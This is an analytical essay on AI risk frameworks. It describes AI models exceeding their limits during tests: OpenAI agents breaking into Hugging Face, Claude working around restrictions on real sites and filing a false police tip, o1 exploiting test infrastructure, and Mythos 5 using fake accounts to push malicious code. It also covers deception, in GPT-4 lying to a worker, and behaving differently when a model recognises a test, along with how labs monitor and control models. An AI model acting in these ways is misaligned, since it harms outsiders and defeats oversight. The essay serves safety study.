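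OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the fault came from seeking users' approval, so their approval could not expose it. Kohn's reply to Rajan in 2005 had a similar weakness, because he cited market prices to answer a worry that risk was mispriced. Some of OpenAI's expert testers did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

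The mechanism was well known. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can reward flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines said its models should not flatter users. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, the company had also described testers who spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it, and had planned to study emotional reliance.

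In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release. It did not announce until 27 October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing. It estimated then that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, which helps explain why a harm that affects a small share of users is still worth testing for.

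The flattering update may not have been the only cause of the October change. In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. That month the company also replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then brought it back for paying customers within days because so many users objected. OpenAI added tests to its routine checks but did not change its Preparedness Framework. Emotional reliance builds up slowly, so it would have had trouble meeting the framework's conditions for a tracked risk.

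### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI traced the July 2026 break-in to its own agents, it paused all runs on its research computers in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

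The incident was only partly responsible for the delay. On 7 August OpenAI had decided that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It later confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for such a model, so some of the delay came from applying that rule as intended.

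The new monitoring goes further than the old rule. It covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not the model is "Critical". Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a probable breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff let the test continue after an alert because they saw no need to stop it.

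OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running it. This extra computing helps explain why the company had monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not monitored the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

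A defence against the attack may already have existed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as believing, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the company's threat model left out the place where those safeguards were needed.

### A new framework that had not appeared

Axios described the August announcement as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework and planned to bring together the safeguards for training and release.

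On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more radical idea: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. The Preparedness Framework adds safeguards when a test shows that a model is dangerous, whereas under a safety case requirement, training would stop unless someone could show that it was safe enough. This would change the Preparedness Framework's basic logic and come close to replacing it, but OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

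OpenAI changed its decisions before it changed its documents. The same day, it announced that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Under the 2025 framework, such a tendency was not by itself a category that could stop a release.

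On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now treats research, internal use and public release as three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet trust alignment alone. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model may have access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and tests the model's alignment beforehand.

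These stages correct the assumption that danger starts with outside users, but they describe current practice. OpenAI's written Preparedness Framework still seems to have been the April 2025 version in early December 2026, more than three months after the August announcement. The safety publications listed in OpenAI's *Safety* between 7 October and 9 November do not include a new framework, and the November account doesn't replace the old thresholds.

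Responsibility for the framework is also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people lead the work on each subject. The danger in July did not fit within any one subject, so it matters whether someone below Jain is responsible for looking at risks across all of them.

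### Did the changes work?

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training exercise found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞. The incident was an unplanned test of OpenAI's new safeguards. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route at two independent layers.

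OpenAI responded much faster in September than it had after the late-June alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, when it took about three weeks to stop the test for good, though the September case was much milder. The isolation had still failed, and the decision to stop took longer than the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August for serious alerts. In November the company introduced a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This speeds up the last step, but most of the September delay came before that step.

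Outsiders will check some of this work. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise.

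The published terms support them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will get the full findings. An internal model carried out most of the July attack, so the public might not learn what Transluce found about a similar model.

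Other parts of the programme are stronger. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert control during training, tests or internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Of the new arrangements, METR's task is the closest to the search for unknown risks that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

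### Tests that affected strangers

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude, like OpenAI's models, had reached other people's systems during evaluations, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions a similar disclosure by Meta. OpenAI also reported separate cases in which its models had reached the public internet during tests run by outside evaluators.

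On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Such a test can involve people who know nothing about it. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm, but Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

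The missing channel here is simpler than in the Hugging Face incident. A test with live internet access exposes strangers to the model before the company has finished checking it. Companies run so many tests that even very rare mistakes matter. If one run in 100,000 did something harmful on a real website, five million runs would produce about 50 such cases.

Evaluators had known for years that tests could involve outsiders. In a test described in OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, testers let the model hire an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if they were talking to a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Staff carried out the model's actions, so they could have stopped it at any point. That protection is lost when thousands of agents run without anyone reading each step.

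Anthropic's response removes the route but doesn't explain why the model takes it. It also makes tests less realistic, because they run without the internet. The UK AI Security Institute had allowed internet access in one of the tests that OpenAI described so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. If developers test only in sealed copies of the web, they may learn less about how a model behaves once people use it.

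### Does the AI Act cover a test?

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers only four months earlier.

Some lawyers think the act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, because legislators reasonably didn't want a university or a start-up to need approval for every experiment. The exemption seems to apply here, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI never meant to sell.

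One argument against applying the exemption is that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. It is hard to see what that word adds if everything before release is exempt. A weaker argument is that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real. The act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is hard to describe that way. The exemption also fits Anthropic's case less well than the other company's. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it sent the false tip, so Anthropic could not easily describe that case as testing before release.

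The EU's 2021 draft missed general-purpose models because its rules were based on a system's intended use. If the lawyers are right, the final act closed that gap but left another with a similar cause. Its rules start when a product reaches the market, so they may miss dangerous tests before then.

### Surprises that changed little

In September 2024, OpenAI described an earlier version of the July 2026 problem in its safety report on the model o1. During a hacking test, a fault kept a target program from starting, which made the task impossible as set. The model searched the network, found a badly configured part of the test's infrastructure, and used it to get the answer. OpenAI wrote that when the model's goal proved impossible, it gathered more resources and used them to achieve the goal in an unexpected way.

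The Hugging Face incident began with the same sequence almost two years later. OpenAI published the 2024 case prominently, yet seven months later it moved long-range autonomy from its tracked risks to its research list, and in July 2026 it still wasn't monitoring hacking tests. The model in 2024 had stayed inside the test environment and harmed nobody, and an engineer could treat the cause as a configuration error.

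In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for one user and threatened others, mostly in long conversations. Microsoft responded within days by limiting conversation length, and later relaxed the limit. OpenAI, whose model Bing used, published its first Preparedness Framework that December. The framework had no category for a chatbot's emotional effect on its users. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests almost two years later.

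These examples suggest that institutions revise their rules when a surprise affects outsiders and becomes public, and that a warning about the same mechanism is often not enough. A few cases can't establish this, especially since surprises that led to changes are easier to find than those that didn't. But it is consistent with what happened in central banking, where economists had described bank runs before 2008 and central banks added banks to their models only after the crisis.

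### Mostly extensions

In all four cases, somebody had seen or described much of the danger before it caused trouble. The rules didn't cover it mainly because they applied only to particular uses of AI, qualities that the company already tested for, or models that had reached the public. The people responsible could therefore have found the gaps by asking what each rule excluded, without imagining a new kind of technology.

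Temporary fixes took days or weeks, while changes to written rules took months or years. A company can pause a test by itself, but a legislature has to negotiate a law and give people time to comply. These reasons are a weaker excuse for OpenAI's unfinished framework, which the company writes alone.

| Surprise | What the rules left out | Who had seen or described it | Change and time taken | Kind of revision |
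|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Models with no single intended use | Future of Life Institute and Bommasani and colleagues, 2021 | Political deal after 12 months; enforcement after 44 | Extension |
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training on approval can reward flattery | Sharma and colleagues, 2023; OpenAI's own guidelines | Withdrawal began after 3 days; emotional reliance tested as standard after 6 months | Extension |
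| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Agents working together and attacking outsiders during a test | Researchers on internal use and on groups of agents, 2025 | Wider monitoring within about 5 weeks; no new framework by early December | Extension so far; safety cases could replace the basic logic |
| Claude's actions on real websites, 2026 | Tests with live internet access can affect strangers | Testers of GPT-4, 2023 | Access suspended more than 2 months after the July disclosure | Neither; Anthropic closed the route |

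## Which mechanisms may AI risk frameworks still be missing?

AI companies make four simplifying choices in their risk frameworks. They assess their own models one at a time, give priority to sudden harm, assume that managers will apply the rules as written, and treat test results as a guide to how a model behaves in use. These choices keep the work manageable, but each can hide a mechanism of harm that researchers have already described. The evidence for these four mechanisms is uneven, so it helps to ask what observation would show whether each one matters.

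### Many agents, few models

Suppose a hundred firms use AI agents to order supplies, answer customers and move money, and most of these agents run on two or three models. All the firms that use a model then share its flaws. The agents also deal with one another, so a wrong figure or a hostile instruction that one agent accepts can reach others through ordinary messages. If the agents react to one another faster than staff can follow, an error in one firm can disrupt many before anyone steps in.

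In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a group of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including network effects, where a small change in one part of a network greatly changes how the whole behaves. Their main criticism is that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

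A shared flaw doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures. Suppose each of the hundred firms has an agent that fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are unrelated, about one firm's agent fails on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, the average is the same, but all hundred agents fail together three or four times a year. Each firm sees a failure rate of 1 per cent in both cases, so it can't detect the difference by testing its own agent.

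Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Firms that rely on the same model resemble banks that hold similar assets, and agents that pass on data and instructions resemble banks that lend to one another. But leverage forced banks to keep selling in 2008, whereas an agent that makes a mistake has no debts that force it to make another. A chain reaction among agents therefore needs something else to amplify it, such as trading agents selling because others are selling.

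Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on how errors build up. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers, and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at first, but under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If accuracy fell by the same proportion with each rewrite, it fell by about 6 per cent each time. A tester who looked at a single rewrite might have found that acceptable.

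Other researchers have studied deliberately planted errors. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for instance, twenty steps are enough to reach a million. Lee and Tiwari got a similar effect with text alone, because each compromised agent passed on the hostile instructions.

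Agents can also copy one another's strategies. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of agents play a repeated game in which cooperation helps everyone but each player gains by being selfish. Later generations could inherit the strategies that had worked. Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, GPT-4 groups began at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 per cent. The models had similar abilities at the start, so a test of ability would not have predicted the difference.

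These experiments used models now two or more generations old, in settings the researchers designed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are better evidence that a discovery can spread quickly among capable agents, but they all belonged to one company. Nobody has yet shown a serious chain reaction between different companies' agents.

Company frameworks hardly cover this channel. Chin classifies AI risks partly by whether they come from one agent or several, and whether they follow a direct path or arise from feedback between parts of a system. Chemical and biological weapons, which every major framework includes, count as a single-agent risk with a direct path. The EU code comes closer because it considers risks that spread, but a developer assesses its own model, and this risk depends on the mix of models that thousands of customers connect.

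There are good reasons to think the risk is small. A developer that finds a flaw in a shared model can correct it for every customer within hours. The market may also become less concentrated, since Hammond and colleagues note that new developers have produced cheaper models of comparable quality. Most firms limit what an agent can do, for example by capping the payments it can make. Automatic systems that react to one another don't always cause lasting damage. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes, partly because trading programs were reacting to one another, but recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

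To settle the question, researchers could measure how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average, which epidemiologists call R. If R is below one, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents on average, or two agents if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until something stops it. Several companies could connect their current agents in a sealed copy of an ordinary supply chain, plant one hostile instruction and track how it spreads. An R well below one across many trials would be strong evidence that this channel is minor.

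### Harm that builds up slowly

People could lose influence over society without any AI system suddenly escaping their control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen through "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", even if no single advance in AI is transformative.

The process might begin when one firm replaces staff with AI to cut costs and its rivals have to follow. As firms need fewer workers, workers lose bargaining power. Governments that depend less on people's work and wages for revenue have less reason to please the public. Officials let AI systems draft rules and decide cases because the systems are quicker. AI-made news and entertainment increasingly shape what people believe and want. Each step looks sensible to the person who takes it, but institutions may end up working efficiently without serving the public,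 which has little power left to change them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a scenario from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many moderate harms weaken society until it can't withstand a further shock. The harms include manipulation, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Kasirzadeh calls this risk accumulative, as opposed to decisive risks such as a sudden AI takeover.

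Moderate harms could matter by gradually reducing a society's ability to absorb shocks. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 10, and AI-related harms reduce that capacity by 3 per cent a year. After twenty years it can absorb only about 5.4. A shock of size 6 would have been harmless at the start but would now cause a breakdown. No single year's harm would have looked like a catastrophe, and investigators would probably blame the shock.

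Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse. In both scenarios, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies they disliked and disagreed about what a technology meant and whom it threatened. Jedlička therefore expects strikes, political movements, differences between countries and sudden reversals rather than the steady decline the scenarios describe.

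The importance of this objection becomes clear when the calculation includes a response. Suppose people notice the damage and each year restore a tenth of the capacity lost since the start. Capacity then settles at about 7.7, and the shock of 6 never causes a breakdown. If they restore only 2 per cent of the loss each year, capacity falls towards 4, and the same shock eventually causes one. In this example, the rate that separates the two outcomes is 4.5 per cent. Two people who agree about the harm AI does can therefore disagree about whether it ends in disaster, because they expect different rates of repair.

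One possible answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that people also lose the power to respond. Strikes, for example, work only while employers need the workers. If people repair harm more slowly as AI spreads, a response that seemed adequate early on may fail later. Repair could also speed up, because people may respond more strongly once the harm is obvious.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is coming. He compares it to a bank run, in which the fear of a failure causes it. Fear of AI could similarly cause severe conflict before AI itself does the damage people fear.

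There is little direct evidence for any of these accounts. AI adoption has been fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and in some countries over half the population used AI. This shows that AI could affect many institutions, but not that people are losing influence over them.

A smaller version of slow accumulation may be easier to study. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how safeguards could weaken inside an AI company that lets agents write its code. Reviewers approve each change separately, and perhaps nobody checks the combined effect of a thousand acceptable changes. Staff may also come to trust the agents and review their work less carefully. The company could lose control of its systems without any single safeguard failing. The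 researchers analysed a generic company reconstructed from public documents, so their work identifies a possible problem but doesn't show that any company has it.

Carlucci and colleagues found that most frameworks treat loss of control as beginning with a misaligned model, and that current risk management barely addresses drift of this kind. Frameworks also contain little about gradual loss of control across society. This risk might meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", since an irreversible loss of influence is irremediable by definition. But it would have trouble meeting the requirements for a measurable capability and for severity in deaths or dollars. The EU code comes closest to covering this risk, since it lists concentration of power among its examples of additional risks.

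Slow harm leaves time for elections, court cases, strikes and new laws, which is the best reason to doubt that it will end in catastrophe. To test whether such corrections are working, independent experts could review a random sample of decisions each year from agencies that use AI to decide benefit claims, and calculate what share of the wrong decisions the agency had already corrected through appeals or staff review. If that share stays steady or rises as AI decides more cases, people are keeping their power to correct the system. A sustained fall across many kinds of institution would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, though it would take years to detect.

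### Fixed bills and impatient rivals

A framework works only if somebody is willing to delay a model when a test result is bad. An AI company's finances can make delay harder. The company signs long contracts for computing, which it must pay for regardless of its sales, so it needs a steady supply of better models to attract enough revenue. If it delays one, customers may move to a rival, but the bills stay the same. Managers therefore have a reason to shorten tests, interpret an ambiguous result favourably or relax a rule. The harm comes later, when people use a model that a company under less financial pressure would have held back.

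Anthropic, for example, listed $895.4 billion in such commitments in the 2 November 2026 version of its application to sell shares to the public, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Some payments extend to 2045. About a quarter of the total, $213.8 billion, depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, so Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount.

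An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). At that rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due. Revenue was still growing quickly, so Anthropic may well have enough to meet them, but it is relying on that growth. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these obligations are fixed while customers can leave at any time.

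Fixed costs magnify the effect of lost sales on profit, much as debt magnifies a bank's losses. Suppose a company has revenue of 80 and costs of 70, so it earns 10, and delaying a model's release reduces its revenue by 5 per cent, or 4. If all its costs are fixed, its profit falls from 10 to 6, a drop of 40 per cent. If only 20 of its costs are fixed and the other 50 shrink in line with sales, its profit falls to 8.5, a drop of 15 per cent. A company with only fixed costs therefore loses much more profit by acting on the same evidence about the model's safety.

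Shareholders may add to the pressure, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argued in June 2026, when Anthropic announced its plan to list its shares. But going public can also make a company easier to check, since outsiders know about these commitments only because Anthropic had to disclose them.

Large bills show that there is financial pressure, but not that it has changed a safety decision. The closest evidence is the New York Times report on the emails in which OpenAI's executives answered security warnings by citing the release schedule, though the executives might have had reasons besides financial pressure for wanting speed.

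Commercial pressure doesn't always override safety concerns, even at a company in close competition with others. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Caution was also unusually easy to justify at the time. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and senators and regulators were asking questions, so releasing a model with known alignment problems could have hurt OpenAI more than delaying it. OpenAI was also able to release a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a six-month delay with no recent scandal, while a rival was gaining customers. Outsiders can also see more easily when a company holds a model back than when it accepts a doubtful result, because accepting the result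 looks like an ordinary release.

The lists of dangers in company frameworks don't include the developer's own finances. OpenAI's framework deals with rivalry mainly through an exception that lets the company relax its safeguards after a competitor's release. Carlucci and colleagues also found that public documents don't name anyone who can pause, restrict or redirect a model's internal use, though they do name someone who can expand its use before an audit is complete. A manager under pressure can more easily ignore a duty that hasn't been assigned to anyone. Companies may have assigned the power to pause without announcing it, and OpenAI has since written new rules about who can stop a test.

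The argument for treating this channel as minor is that safety is often profitable. Companies that buy AI agents don't want them to break into other firms or delete files, and a serious accident could cost a developer more than a late release. This argument is strongest for faults that customers would notice and weaker for a rare disaster that mostly harms strangers, because the developer would bear only part of the harm.

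Outside evaluators could check directly whether money affects companies' safety decisions. Before every major release, a company would record how long it planned to spend on safety tests and which results would cause a delay. Evaluators would later compare the plan with what happened. If companies cut testing short or accept borderline results more often when a rival has just released a model or a large payment is due, money is affecting their decisions. Companies make only a few major releases a year, so evaluators would need to combine records from several companies.

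Some economists and investors have a separate worry about the same contracts. If demand for AI disappoints, companies may be unable to pay for data centres, and the losses could spread to lenders, suppliers and shareholders. Such a financial crisis would not require an unsafe model. Developers could also weaken their safety decisions without any crash, and the two dangers might occur at different times, since rivalry is probably strongest during a boom.

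### Tests that models recognise

Frameworks depend on tests, so anything that makes test results misleading affects the assessment of every danger they cover. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in a situation it believes is real. The developer would then base safeguards on test behaviour that does not match how the model behaves after release.

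Economists know a closely related problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a pattern in past data can disappear once a government relies on it. His best-known example concerned inflation and unemployment. Suppose the true relation, in percentages, is:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people are used to inflation of 2 per cent. In a year when it is unexpectedly 4 per cent, firms mistake the general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products, so they hire more workers and unemployment drops from 5 to 4 per cent. An economist who looks only at past inflation and unemployment sees that two more points of inflation go with one point less unemployment. The government therefore aims for 6 per cent inflation, hoping to reduce unemployment to 3 per cent. But people soon learn to expect 6 per cent, so unemployment returns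 to 5 per cent and inflation remains higher than before.

The economist had measured the pattern correctly. The pattern failed because it depended on people's expectations, which were missing from the data and changed under the new policy.

With AI tests, the missing variable is whether the model thinks it is in a test. The rate of bad behaviour that a developer measures is:

measured rate = s × (rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

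Here s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs, the developer measures a rate of about 0.6 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real uses, the rate there is about 4.5 per cent, more than seven times as high.

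Suppose the next model behaves in the same way but suspects a test in 99 per cent of test runs. The measured rate of bad behaviour falls by three-quarters, to about 0.15 per cent. The developer may credit better training, although the model is no safer in real use.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested in one kind of scenario. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The next month Anthropic reported results from a different test, in which models worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5 had used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39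 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Training may explain most of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from these two percentages alone.

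Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

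A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic has looked for a link between the two with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that cites these figures, mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. A choice that depends on suspicion might be a refusal to do harm or a decision to use simpler wording.

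Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that other people used. It created fake accounts and used them to press a real developer to approve the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran simulated copies of the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

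Besides making test results misleading, a model's awareness of testing can cause harm in a second way. A model at work in the real world could wrongly conclude that it is in a test, decide that its actions have no consequences, and hurt somebody. This mistake could become more common as models grow more suspicious, especially if developers make their tests look more like ordinary work.

The belief that a situation is simulated may also be partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

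This advice shows one limit of the comparison with Lucas. His critique casts doubt on a past pattern whatever that pattern shows, but when a model recognises a test, a failure is still informative and only a pass becomes harder to interpret.

Another difference is that developers can run experiments that economists can't. A developer can run the same model on the same task thousands of times and change only the clues that suggest a test, whereas no government can repeat a year with the same people and different expectations. The developer can also try to suppress the model's internal signs of suspicion and see whether its behavior changes.

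The comparison is closest when developers train a model in response to its test results. If they penalise it for leaving its sandbox during a test, it may learn not to leave sandboxes, or it may learn not to leave them when the situation looks like a test, and it would get the same score either way. By relying on the test, the developers have then helped to weaken the link between the score and real behaviour, as the government's reliance on past inflation data did in Lucas's example. This can happen even if the model isn't planning to deceive anyone.

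The equivalent of economists' microfoundations, which policy doesn't change, would be a disposition that stays the same whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's written principles for Claude tell it to behave consistently in both cases, according to cheema. But developers still need some way to check that training has worked.

AI companies know about this channel, unlike some of the others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report also has sections on models that are misaligned only in certain contexts, and one of its formal claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient". OpenAI has kept sandbagging, a related problem, on its research list, so it can't trigger safeguards by itself. Frameworks therefore mention the problem mostly as a reason to doubt a result, and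 they generally don't specify how much weaker a good result is as evidence when the model suspected a test.

Evaluation awareness would matter little if models that noticed a test behaved as they would have anyway. A well-trained model might do this, just as people often work in their usual way when they know a colleague will check the result. Developers also have other evidence, including records of how models behave in real use. These records would soon reveal a large gap between test results and real behavior for common faults, but they help less with rare and severe actions, for which developers rely on tests the most.

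A developer could settle much of the question by publishing the rate of bad behaviour at several levels of suspicion, for the same model and tasks. If the rate hardly changes when researchers raise or suppress the model's suspicion, the worry is largely unfounded for those tasks. If it changes severalfold, researchers would need to recheck every earlier pass. They would also have to confirm that their method changed only the model's suspicion, and not its general caution or capability.

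### Which candidates have the best evidence?

Evaluation awareness has the strongest evidence. Several organisations have found it in models from different developers, and Anthropic's audit has linked it to a model's choices. There is still no figure for how much it changes dangerous behaviour. Interaction among agents has the next strongest evidence, because experiments show how errors spread, and in the Hugging Face incident capable agents shared what they found. Nobody has shown a serious failure spreading between agents of different firms.

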